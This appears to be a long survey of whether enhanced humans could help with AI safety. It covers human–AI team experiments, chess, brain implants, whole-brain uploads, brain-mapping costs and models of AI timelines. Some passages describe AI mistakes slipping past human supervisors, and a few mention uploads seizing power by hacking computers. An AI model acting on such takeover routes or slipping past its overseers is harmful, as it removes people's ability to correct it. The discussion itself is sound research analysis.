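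When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One set of experiments in the review shows both patterns with the same design. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the team 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it, while people who are bad at it can't and so overrule good advice.

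Experts can also misuse AI advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came from the same scan.

The AI systems in those experiments were mostly simple classifiers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, it again found that teams beat people alone, by 0.53, enough to move an average person past about 70 per cent of people working without AI. Far fewer experiments had also tested the AI alone. In those, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The uncertainty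 range overlaps with the 2024 result, so there is no clear sign that teams have become worse.

Teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. This supports dividing work sensibly between people and AI more than merging them, but the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The 2024 review also found small gains in creative tasks such as writing, but these were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All the papers were peer-reviewed, which takes time, so many of the AI systems they studied were already out of date.

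### Mistakes that people can still catch

People can improve an AI's work without being better than it, as long as they make different mistakes. Two studies from 2026 measured how often this happens in tasks that matter for supervising AI, such as checking facts and noticing deception.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the main set of test questions, the AI was right 68.9 per cent of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9 per cent of the time. On 8.9 per cent of questions the people were right and the AI was wrong, so a method that always chose correctly between them could have scored nearly 78 per cent. The researchers' best method, which chose according to how confident each was, scored 69.3 per cent. It improved so little on the AI alone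 mainly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found more potential for improving judgements by adding people to AI. The study collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Groups of three people scored 62.5 per cent by majority vote, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 65.3 per cent. On 12.7 per cent of items, the people were right and the AI was wrong. The people's mistakes also differed more from the AI's than a second AI's mistakes did, so adding people offered more potential improvement than adding another AI. But the researchers chose tasks that were difficult for AI systems, and the potential improvement would probably be smaller on easier ones.

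AI assistance made people less useful as a check on the AI. Shi and colleagues showed some participants the AI's leading answers with short explanations. On items that the AI got wrong on its own, the groups' accuracy fell from 37 to 21 per cent. A second method, which split questions into smaller parts and usually filled in suggested answers, lowered accuracy on these items from 36 to 22 per cent. Accuracy rose on the items that the AI got right, which offset the loss and left overall scores almost unchanged. The comparison wasn't a fully controlled experiment, but the result matches Xu and colleagues' finding that people gained from AI suggestions mostly by accepting correct ones.

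This is a serious problem for merging people with AI. A human supervisor is valuable because she may notice what the AI has missed. If a closer connection makes her think more like the AI, she may answer faster and agree more often but catch fewer errors.

Teams can still do very well in the right setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a question-answering game in which people alone got just over a third of the answers right, and a randomly chosen AI partner got a little over half. Teams of people and AIs scored 81.7 per cent. Always picking the better of a team's AI partners for each question would have given only about 75 per cent, so the people did more than choose well between the AIs. They rejected all the AI answers in 7.7 per cent of cases. Even weak players can therefore improve a team if they recognise good answers and occasionally supply one that the AIs missed.

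### The lesson of chess

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing together. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in Spain in a match where both could consult computers. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in a match without computers. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

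In 2005 the website Playchess held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were skilled at getting their programs to examine the right positions and at comparing the results. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that a good process for working with the machines mattered more than the strength of either the player or the computer.

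Supporters of human–AI teams often cite this tournament, but the teams' advantage didn't last. As chess programs improved, players found fewer moves worth correcting, and programs playing alone caught up with the teams. In correspondence chess, where leading players may use computers for days on each move, almost every game now ends in a draw. A careful person may still improve the play there, but perfect play probably leads to a draw, so the results would hardly show it.

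People remained useful in chess for about a decade after a machine beat the world champion, much longer than Shulman's weeks or months. But chess is a fixed game, and human programmers improved its programs gradually. An AI that could speed up its own development might pass through the same stage far more quickly. Better cooperation also wouldn't have preserved the teams' advantage indefinitely, because once the program's move is nearly always best, the team does best by playing it.

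### What a direct connection might change

None of these experiments used a neural link. Participants read the AI's answers on a screen, often after little training and with little at stake. The results therefore don't rule out that someone who had worked with an AI through an implant for years might learn to sense when it was unreliable.

An implant might also pick up information that people don't report well. Davide Valeriani and colleagues had groups search for a target in briefly shown pictures while scalp sensors recorded their brain activity. A computer used the recordings and reaction times to estimate each person's confidence, and gave more weight to confident votes. The groups decided more accurately this way than by simple majority. Xu and colleagues found that the main obstacle to better teamwork between people and AI was choosing well when to rely on the person and when to rely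 on the AI, so a confidence signal could help. It wouldn't help when the person was confident but wrong. A headset might also provide the signal without surgery.

The most ambitious proposals would change how a person thinks, which no experiment with a screen can imitate. If a device let someone hold a hundred steps of an argument in mind at once, that person might understand AI reasoning that baffles everyone today. To find out whether an implant has any such effect, researchers would have to give the same people the same AI system, first through a screen and then through the implant, and compare how many of the AI's mistakes they caught. People who have implants today use them to regain the ability to type and speak.

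## Uploading people before superintelligence: proposals, dangers and the state of brain mapping

A brain–computer interface leaves the brain running at its usual speed, but uploads could run faster. Uploads made before superintelligence could use the extra time to work on alignment. Critics doubt that anyone can make them soon enough, and some fear that the attempt would produce dangerous AI first.

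### A century of research in a year

Salamon's *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, an early talk based on joint work with Shulman, uses the history of the atomic bomb to explain the appeal of uploading people first. The United States built the bomb about four years before the next country. If a project with a similar lead uploaded its researchers and ran them at a thousand times human speed, they would have the equivalent of four thousand years to work on safety before a rival caught up.

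Suppose a laboratory makes ten uploaded copies of one alignment researcher and runs each at 100 times human speed. In a calendar year they do 1,000 person-years of work, but each copy lives through only 100 years. If a theory needs 300 years of work in which each step depends on the one before, the copies will take three calendar years to finish it, and adding more copies won't speed it up.

| Team | Person-years of work per calendar year | Years of work in sequence |
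|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 ordinary researchers | 1,000 | 1 |
| 100 copies at 10 times human speed | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10 copies at 100 times human speed | 1,000 | 100 |

The copies would share the original person's blind spots, so ten of them would probably catch fewer mistakes than ten different people. Extra speed would also help only with thinking. A three-month training run would feel like 25 years to an upload running at 100 times human speed, so work that depends on experiments with large AI systems would go little faster than it does now. Salamon sees an advantage in this, because if computers seem to improve slowly, uploads have longer to understand each generation of AI before a more powerful one arrives.

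### Davidad's plan

In 2023 David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, proposed a way to produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He discussed it in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue with Lisa Thiergart of MIRI, the host jacobjacob, and Anders Sandberg, who wrote a 2008 roadmap for brain emulation with Bostrom. Researchers would record the activity of small pieces of living human brain tissue, then preserve and scan them, and train software to predict the activity from the scans. Once the predictions were good enough, they would scan a whole preserved brain and use the software to turn the scan into a running model.

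The argument for the plan starts with how quickly people react. Neurons must respond even faster, which leaves time for chemicals to diffuse only across a synapse, the tiny gap where one neuron signals to another. Everything else that matters for fast thought must therefore be electrical, and voltages arise only across cell membranes. So a scan could ignore most of the cell, including the chemical marks on its DNA, and focus on membranes and synapses.

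The shapes of the membranes may not be enough, because proteins embedded in the membranes determine how a neuron responds to a signal. One participant thought that dozens of kinds of protein might matter, and gave a 70 per cent chance that they would be an obstacle. To see the proteins, technicians would use expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue with a water-absorbing gel, and label each kind with its own combination of fluorescent dyes. It is uncertain whether this can label enough kinds.

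Swelling a human brain elevenfold in each direction for the scan would turn 1,400 cubic centimetres of tissue into about 1.9 cubic metres. One fast microscope would take about six million years to image that, so finishing in ten years would require some 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. X-rays from particle accelerators could do the scan for about $3 billion, but they can't distinguish many kinds of protein. The cheaper method would work only if software could infer the proteins from a neuron's shape, and researchers would still need labelled samples from every brain area to find out whether it can.

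Another worry in the dialogue is that researchers wouldn't learn enough from their failures. If a model behaved wrongly, the fault might lie in the software, the scan, the recording or some process nobody had thought to measure. Researchers could hide the fault by adjusting the model until it fitted. Lab-grown clumps of human neurons would allow many quick tests, but a clump has no behaviour to check. With a worm, researchers could test whether the upload remembered where the original had found food.

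The most important objection for alignment research came from a commenter, who said that the argument from reaction speed covers what people do in a few seconds, whereas solving a hard problem takes much longer and may depend on slower changes in the brain. According to jacobjacob, davidad has said that an upload might resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories after brain surgery. An upload with that condition could not spend a century building a theory.

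### An upload as guardian

Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes instead that the first upload stop anyone from building a self-improving superintelligence. Turchin assumes that nobody can make one safe, so he considers prevention the best remaining option. The upload would run on most of the world's computers, watch for dangerous projects and stop them.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel coined the term "AI Nanny" for a mildly superintelligent guardian. Turchin prefers to use an upload because it would start with human values, people could follow its thoughts, and it couldn't easily redesign its own brain, which would be too complex to hold in its memory. He would choose someone who had trained for years in moral philosophy and AI safety and who accepted frequent copying and restarting. He estimates that running an upload 1,000 times faster would raise its performance only by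 about the logarithm of 1,000. This limit would make the guardian less dangerous, but also less likely to complete a century of research in a year.

Turchin himself raises many objections, including that people abuse power, get depressed and resent confinement, and that a slightly faulty upload might have almost human but disastrous values. He answers that testing and help from specialised AI systems could correct such faults. Testing is a weak safeguard, as it is for enhanced researchers who build a superintelligence, because the greatest temptation comes after the tests are over. Turchin also accepts that uploading lags far behind AI. He thinks the most likely guardian is a government body such as the US National Security Agency, equipped with specialised AI.

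### An economy run by uploads

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes an upload economy that would begin once renting an upload cost less than hiring a person. Hanson expects competition between copies to push their wages down towards the cost of running them. Uploads might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people, so the economy could grow far faster than today's. Market forces would decide whom firms copy, and *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) discusses what that would mean for AI safety.

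Hanson expects most of these uploads to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people now. He has weaker evidence that they would also cooperate better and prepare more carefully for disasters. Eth thinks such workers would have a better chance of building superintelligence safely. But employers would choose uploads for their profitability, not their ethics, and intense competition might lead firms to skip safety work. Hanson also assumes that uploading arrives long before AI could do the same jobs. If AI came first and cost less, firms would have little reason to hire uploads.

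### Brain-like AI could come first

Research on uploading could speed up AI long before it produced an upload. An upload has to copy almost everything that makes a brain work, but AI developers could benefit from understanding any one part. If neuroscientists discovered how neurons adjust their connections during learning, for example, programmers could try the same rule in an AI immediately, while uploading a person would still take years of work on scanning and on the rest of the brain. A project that solved most of the problem and then stalled might therefore give AI developers a powerful new method without producing any uploads.

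Shortcuts would add to the danger. Where researchers can't measure a process in the brain, they can train software to fill the gap, but it is easier to train software to be useful than to give it human motives. The result might behave like the original person for half a minute, then less and less like her over the following days. Eth argues that AI loosely based on the brain is the least safe kind, because it is messier than AI designed from scratch, and so harder to align, but lacks the compassion that a faithful copy of a decent person would have. Secrecy might contain the problem, but only if a large project could retain its staff and hide its methods for many years.

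*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo whose author made many of the estimates with the AI system Claude, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by roughly a day. It attributes about 3 per cent of AI progress to neuroscience and treats $100 million as about 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience funding. But neuroscience may have contributed so little because nobody yet understands brains well, and a project close to producing an upload would have changed that. The estimate is therefore more reassuring about modest spending than about a project large enough to succeed. Scanning is probably safer to fund than modelling, since a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how neurons learn.

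### Uploads who change or seize power

Salamon warns that copies of a single person could form a "clan" and take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking into more computers. Eth thinks an early takeover is unlikely because billions of people already have human-level intelligence and none of them has taken over. Unlike an upload, though, none of those people could make a thousand copies of themselves.

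Peter Eckersley and Sandberg argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013) that the danger of uploading depends heavily on computer security. If owners can keep control of their machines, an upload who wants to multiply must pay for computing time, and uploading is comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, uploading could upset the balance of power between countries. They also think uploading would be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. That conflicts with the plan to gain thinking time, which needs very fast computers. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research, which would make spillover to AI harder to prevent.

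Even a trustworthy researcher might change once uploaded. In the example of ten copies, each lives through a century while people outside age by a year. If her supervisor takes a minute to answer a question, she waits an hour and forty minutes. For most of that century she would have only her own copies for company, and nobody knows how a human mind would cope. Salamon suggests that an upload could save a copy of herself at a productive moment and restart from it once her outlook had changed. The restarted copy would lack everything she had learned since, so the laboratory would have to balance keeping her stable against letting her gain experience.

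### The second transition

Uploads could also build machine superintelligence sooner than people could. Salamon therefore describes a world with uploads as unstable, since it would lead to superintelligence unless someone stopped AI research for good. Eth reports Bostrom's objection that humanity would then face two dangerous transitions instead of one, and replies that capable, fast-thinking uploads could make the later transition much safer.

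Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence without uploads carries a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that the arrival of uploads carries a 10 per cent risk. Developing uploads first then reduces the total risk only if it cuts the risk from the later transition to superintelligence to below about 22 per cent. If it cuts that risk to 10 per cent, the total is 19 per cent.

But a project to make uploads may fail. If it has a one-in-four chance of success, and failure leaves behind knowledge that raises the risk from AI to 35 per cent, the overall risk is 31 per cent, slightly worse than if nobody had tried. If that knowledge raises the risk to only 31 per cent, the overall risk is 28 per cent. Someone who would welcome uploads could therefore still oppose the research if success is unlikely and partial results are dangerous.

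### What researchers have mapped

Software traces a wiring diagram, called a connectome, from images of a preserved brain, and people have to correct the software's mistakes. Modellers then write an equation for each neuron, set its parameters using recordings from living brains, and connect the running model to a virtual or robotic body.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. An AI trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood event the diary left out, it would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it couldn't.

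| Animal | Neurons in the brain | What researchers have mapped | What models reproduce |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 (whole nervous system) | Everything | Crawling, without learning |
| Fruit fly | about 139,000 | The whole brain | Responses such as feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small pieces | Activity in parts such as a column of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Small pieces | Simplified activity, with mostly guessed wiring |

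In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. Its researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal while it watched videos. Modellers need such matched data to learn how a neuron's structure relates to its activity, but Zanichelli and colleagues call them exceptionally rare.

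In 2024, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of a similar volume of human cortex, roughly a millionth of a brain. According to the 2026 memo, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the software's tracing of each neuron. At that rate, correcting the tracing of a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours.

### What the models leave out

The fruit fly is the best test so far of what a complete map can do. In 2024 a group at Berkeley modeled every neuron in the fly's connectome with the same simple equation, so that each adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes the fly extend its proboscis to feed. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) reports that some of the model's predictions matched the group's tests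 on living flies and some didn't. The map supplied only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. A separate program had predicted which chemical each synapse used, and the group gave all the neurons the same threshold because nobody could measure each neuron's own.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video shows a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head, turning towards a smell and eating. Eon's engineers had to add a good deal to the measured wiring, though some press reports described the work as uploading consciousness. The Berkeley model has limits too. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and that the model doesn't fly, socialise or learn.

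The roundworm shows that a wiring map alone isn't enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had its connectome for nearly four decades and still have no faithful emulation, partly because recordings of its neural activity are limited. The best recordings capture about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is held still. Recording is harder when the worm moves freely, because it twists.

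The largest human-scale simulation, run in 2024 at Fudan University in China, modeled 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so about five minutes of brain activity took roughly ten hours to compute. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of the usual number of synapses. The run showed that computers can handle networks of that size, but it didn't reproduce anyone's thoughts or memories.

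Most models also keep the strength of every connection fixed, so they can't learn. To model learning, researchers need to know how synapses change over hours and days. But microscopes that show synapses clearly enough destroy the tissue, so each sample records only one moment. The 2026 memo estimates that a million laboratory measurements of these changes would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Its author doesn't know how many would be enough. An inaccurate upload could be "effectively drunk or insane". Even small errors might matter a lot, since drugs and minor genetic differences can change how people feel and learn.

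### Cost, dates and speed

Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron in the original roundworm project and about $100 per neuron in recent work on fish larvae. At that rate, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. Schons expects new methods to cut the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain to $100 million, or less than $1.50 per neuron. Expansion microscopy lets researchers use cheaper light microscopes, coloured protein labels help them tell neighbouring neurons apart, and software from Google can do much of the proofreading.

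| Brain | Source of estimate | Method | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mouse | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | Electron microscopes and human proofreading | $7–21 billion | Up to 17 years |
| Mouse | Schons | Expansion, protein labels and AI proofreading | $100 million | About 5 years |
| Human | Dialogue on davidad's plan | Expansion with many protein labels | $120 billion | 10 years |
| Human | Dialogue on davidad's plan | X-rays | $3 billion | 10 years |
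| Human | 2026 memo | Electron microscopes | About $100 billion | Depends on number of microscopes |
| Human | 2026 memo | Expansion with faster microscopes | About $4 billion | 1 year |

The estimates for a human brain mainly cover the scanning equipment, and both low estimates rely on improvements nobody has yet demonstrated. The X-ray figure assumes scanning becomes ten times faster. The $4 billion figure combines the speed of one kind of microscope with the resolution of another.

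Schons thinks the first human emulation will probably come within a few decades, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar estimate. Earlier projects were too optimistic. Blue Brain started work on a digital rodent brain in 2005, and the European Union's Human Brain Project later pursued related goals with about €1 billion. Both produced useful tools, but several of Blue Brain's original goals "proved harder to reach than expected", according to the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

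New projects are still starting. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether it is useful or feasible. The model will be a simulation rather than an upload unless it also reproduces the causal processes inside the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. According to the memo, AGI will probably arrive before uploading.

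Even a successful upload might run too slowly for the original plan. According to the memo's calculations, one upload would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and could run at up to about five times human speed. The chips would have to update the model every ten-thousandth of a second of brain time and exchange signals before the next update. At 100 times human speed, they would have a millionth of a second for each update, about as long as one message takes to make a round trip across the network.

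At five times human speed, the ten copies would do 50 person-years of work in a calendar year, but each would do only five years of work in sequence. To reach 1,000 person-years, the laboratory would need 200 copies and four million chips, about a tenth of the memo's estimate of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026. Renting the chips would cost some $70 billion a year, and each copy would still do only five years of work in sequence. Salamon's four-year lead would allow 20 years of sequential work instead of four thousand. An hour of an upload's work would cost 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a senior professional's, so Hanson's economy couldn't begin until the price fell a long way.

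These limits apply to present hardware, and chips designed for emulation might do better. A laboratory could also train a smaller neural network to imitate the upload with much less computation. But that network would be a simulation of her, and it might imitate her well for a few seconds without keeping her motives over years of research.

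## Models and forecasts of whether enhancement could arrive in time

Uploads and strongly enhanced researchers are probably decades away, and AI may cause a catastrophe before either exists. Benson-Tilsen uses a simple model to estimate how much it would help to get them sooner. It starts from the annual hazard, which is the chance that catastrophic AI arrives in a given year if it has not already arrived.

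### What ten years are worth

If the hazard is h, the world has a 1 − h chance of getting through one year and a (1 − h)^n chance of getting through n years. Suppose enhanced people would end the danger for good in year 50, and extra work on enhancement now would let them do it in year 40. The extra work changes the outcome only if the catastrophe would have come between those dates, and the probability of that is

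(1 − h)^40 − (1 − h)^50

With an annual hazard of 5 per cent, the world has a 12.9 per cent chance of reaching year 40 and a 7.7 per cent chance of reaching year 50, so shortening the wait by ten years adds about 5 percentage points. With an annual hazard of 10 per cent, it adds about 1 point. Benson-Tilsen gives these two cases and considers even one point very valuable. The other figures in the table follow from the same formula.

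| Annual hazard | Years until catastrophe is more likely than not | Points saved by moving the remedy from year 50 to 40 | Points saved by moving it from year 20 to 10 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 34 | 8.2 | 14.9 |
| 5% | 14 | 5.2 | 24.0 |
| 10% | 7 | 1.0 | 22.7 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.01 | 9.6 |

A pause that cut the annual hazard from 5 to 2 per cent would raise the value of getting enhancement ten years sooner from about 5 percentage points to 8. That is close to the maximum, which occurs at a hazard of 2.2 per cent. If the hazard is much higher, the catastrophe has usually happened before year 40, while a much lower hazard leaves less danger to remove. The pause alone would help more than faster enhancement, because it would raise the chance of reaching year 50 without a catastrophe from 7.7 to 36 per cent.

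Benson-Tilsen points out that getting the remedy a year sooner is worth as much as making a pause last a year longer. This is exactly true if the pause removes the hazard completely. If the pause only cuts the hazard from 5 to 2 per cent, each year of it is worth as much as getting the remedy about seven months sooner.

The last column shows why speed matters to people who expect AI soon. At a hazard of 10 per cent, moving a remedy from year 20 to year 10 is worth more than twenty times as much as moving one from year 50 to year 40. At 20 per cent, it is worth about 800 times as much. But the faster methods are less likely to work. Suppose reprogenetics has a 30 per cent chance of providing the remedy on the slow schedule, and some treatment for adults has a 5 per cent chance on the fast one. At a hazard of 2 per cent, speeding up reprogenetics saves 2.4 points and speeding up the adult treatment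 saves 0.7. At 5 per cent, the savings are similar, at 1.5 and 1.2 points. At 10 per cent, the adult treatment saves more, 1.1 points against 0.3.

### The wait for children to grow up

Benson-Tilsen published a fuller version of the model in *The benefit of intervening sooner* (tsvibt, 2022), which allows for uncertainty about how long the work will take. The benefit of starting a plan at time s₁ instead of the later time s₂ is

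∫ f(t) × [F(t + s₂) − F(t + s₁)] dt

Here f(t) is the probability density for the plan taking t years, and F(x) is the chance that the catastrophe has happened by year x. For each t, the bracket is the chance that the catastrophe happens between the early and late finishes.

In his main example, a method of enhancement has no effect for the first 20 years after it is invented. The enhanced people must then complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average. If the annual hazard is 5 per cent, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 lowers the overall risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in 10 years instead of 15 lowers it by 1.8. If the annual hazard is 3 per cent, having the method in 10 years instead of 15 lowers the overall risk by 3.1 points.

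The 20-year wait causes much of the difficulty. On these assumptions, a method that arrived in five years would have about a 10 per cent chance of leading to a solution before the catastrophe. If it worked on adults who were already researchers, and so needed no wait, the chance would be about 29 per cent.

Twenty years is a reasonable estimate of how long an enhanced child would take to become an active researcher. One critic of reprogenetics allowed 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen preferred 15 to 20, because he thought von Neumann began to make significant contributions to mathematics at about 20. Von Neumann is an optimistic standard even for strongly enhanced children, and their research might need more training than mathematics does.

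### What the model assumes

The formula assumes the remedy works once it arrives. If enhanced people might fail, the result has to be multiplied by their chance of success. At a hazard of 5 per cent and a one-in-five chance of success, the ten years save 1 point instead of 5. Benson-Tilsen says the figures also need scaling down for the chance that AI never causes a catastrophe.

The model also leaves out any harm from enhancement. It treats catastrophe as certain without the remedy, so enhanced people who speed up AI and then fail to make it safe do not lower the world's chance of survival. They could lower it if something else might have prevented the catastrophe. Suppose ordinary alignment research would succeed in year 60 anyway. At an annual hazard of 5 per cent, the world has a 4.6 per cent chance of lasting that long. If enhancement arrives in year 30 and raises the hazard to 6 per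 cent, the chance falls to 3.4 per cent. The enhancement programme would then need about a 15 per cent chance of finding its own solution by year 40 to offset the added risk.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence lowers the total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others, because people remain exposed to those other risks during the delay. It counts cognitive enhancement among the things that could make AI safer over time. But war could make AI more dangerous, as could a stock of unused computing power that lets developers advance suddenly.

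The constant hazard is the least realistic assumption, because nobody knows what the hazard is. Someone who thinks it is equally likely to be 2 or 20 per cent might put the average, 11 per cent, into the formula and conclude that the ten years save about 0.7 percentage points. The correct method is to calculate each case separately and average the results, which gives 4.1 points. Almost all of that comes from the 2 per cent case, where AI is slow. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive soon, but is not too sure, can therefore still see some value in slow enhancement.

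### When forecasters expect AGI

Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, is among those who expect it soonest. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive to delay it. When a reader asked how recent models had changed the group's forecasts, one member gave a median of 2028 or 2029, without specifying the milestone, and added "not sure".

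A slower forecaster might give AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. That implies about 2 per cent a year, while a median of 2028 or 2029 implies 20 to 30 per cent, so the two forecasts correspond roughly to the top and bottom rows of the table. If every arrival were catastrophic, as the model assumes, moving a remedy from year 50 to year 40 would be worth nearly 700 times as much on the slow forecast as at a hazard of 20 per cent a year. If only one arrival in ten were catastrophic, the benefit would be a tenth as large in both cases, or 0.8 percentage points on the slow forecast.

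The forecasters who expect fast AI progress have a good recent record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* credits the team's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the scenario's authors, came second among 413 entries in a contest to forecast AI in 2025. A few good forecasts are limited evidence about the next twenty years, but they are a reason to give the slow forecast less than half the weight. Even with a quarter of the weight, it would add 2 points to the value of the ten years, before any allowance for failure.

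Under either forecast, enhanced children would have little time to grow up before AGI arrives. A child born in October 2026 would be two or three at the AI Futures Project member's median date and 23 or 24 in 2050. But embryo selection can currently add only a few IQ points. If laboratories took ten years to make strong reprogenetics work, the first children would reach 20 in about 2057. Even under the slow forecast, there is nearly an even chance that AGI will have arrived by then.

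### Benson-Tilsen's doubts about short forecasts

Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone should be very confident, for example more than 80 per cent, that AGI will arrive within 15 years. An 80 per cent chance over 15 years is equivalent to a chance of about 10 per cent each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. At that rate, his ten years are worth one point.

His main argument is that today's AI systems get most of their ability by imitating what people have already worked out and written down. They do well where people have left plenty of examples, which would explain their rapid progress even if they aren't good at working things out themselves. He thinks people are still much better at learning from little data and inventing useful concepts. He also expects AI to do little for the most important AI research, because a shortage of code never held that research back.

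AI systems haven't learned everything by imitating people. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* points out that AlphaZero needed no human examples, and that much of training is now practice on tasks whose results are easy to check. Benson-Tilsen accepts that such practice has contributed, but he thinks most of what the systems can do still comes from human examples.

The imitation argument is harder to apply to mathematics, because new proofs can't simply be copied. The AI that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad was working on new problems. But Benson-Tilsen has in mind something closer to inventing the concepts that make a new field possible than to proving theorems.

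The rise of coding agents in 2026 tests Benson-Tilsen's view that the important AI research depends on ideas, but the test is not yet decisive. One *AI 2040* author thinks AI companies are close to automating their research and development. If Benson-Tilsen is right, very fast coding agents could take over most of the programming and still leave AGI a long way off.

None of this justifies near-certainty that AGI is close. Benson-Tilsen's case for slow enhancement requires only a modest chance that AI progress stalls or that governments slow it down.

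### A plan for slowing down

*AI 2040* describes such a slowdown in its main scenario, Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten calls it a wish list. The United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and to check each other's compliance, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries use the decade to solve alignment and to spread the technology's power widely. AI would still transform the economy, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

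Under Plan A, AI companies must publish their research but not the models themselves. This reduces the reward for inventing better algorithms, because competitors can copy them at once. Progress then comes mostly from adding chips, which are easier to monitor, and each country can threaten to destroy the other's chips if the other breaks the agreement. Plan A estimates that a secret project might have computing power equal to 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world would have the equivalent of 200 million by early 2029. It also expects better lie detectors to make cheating harder, which is close to the one use that Shulman saw for brain–computer interfaces.

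Several readers thought some AI development would escape Plan A's controls. One argued that researchers who could publish freely would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. An author replied that the plan does try to slow work on algorithms. Another reader doubted that regulators could slow it by more than a factor of two, because they would struggle to tell harmless improvements from dangerous ones and would have many other complaints to deal with. That reader would rather destroy the factories that make advanced chips, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild.

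Plan A's decade-long slowdown is too short for reprogenetics, because a child born when it starts in 2030 would be ten when superintelligence arrived. Plan A also outlines a shutdown, Plan S, which some supporters hope would last more than 25 years. It calls Plan S a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A, but raises the concern that the agreement would eventually collapse and the race would resume.

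That worry matters even more for enhancement. If a shutdown had a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 30 per cent chance of lasting 40 years. If strong reprogenetics takes until 2036, the children take 20 years to grow up and, as in Benson-Tilsen's model, their research takes another 20, they would finish in 2076. A shutdown that began in 2030 would then have to last 46 years.

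### The dispute over waiting for enhanced people

When a reader asked why Plan S didn't mention human enhancement, one of the scenario's authors gave several reasons, including that the topic would "raise a lot of hackles" and that enhancement seemed less important to him than to others. Wiser public debate, reliable lie detectors, or a rule that developers must prove their systems safe could also make the world better prepared for superintelligence. Enhancement might make things worse if very clever children raced to build superintelligence, or if a million people used brain implants that made them slightly insane.

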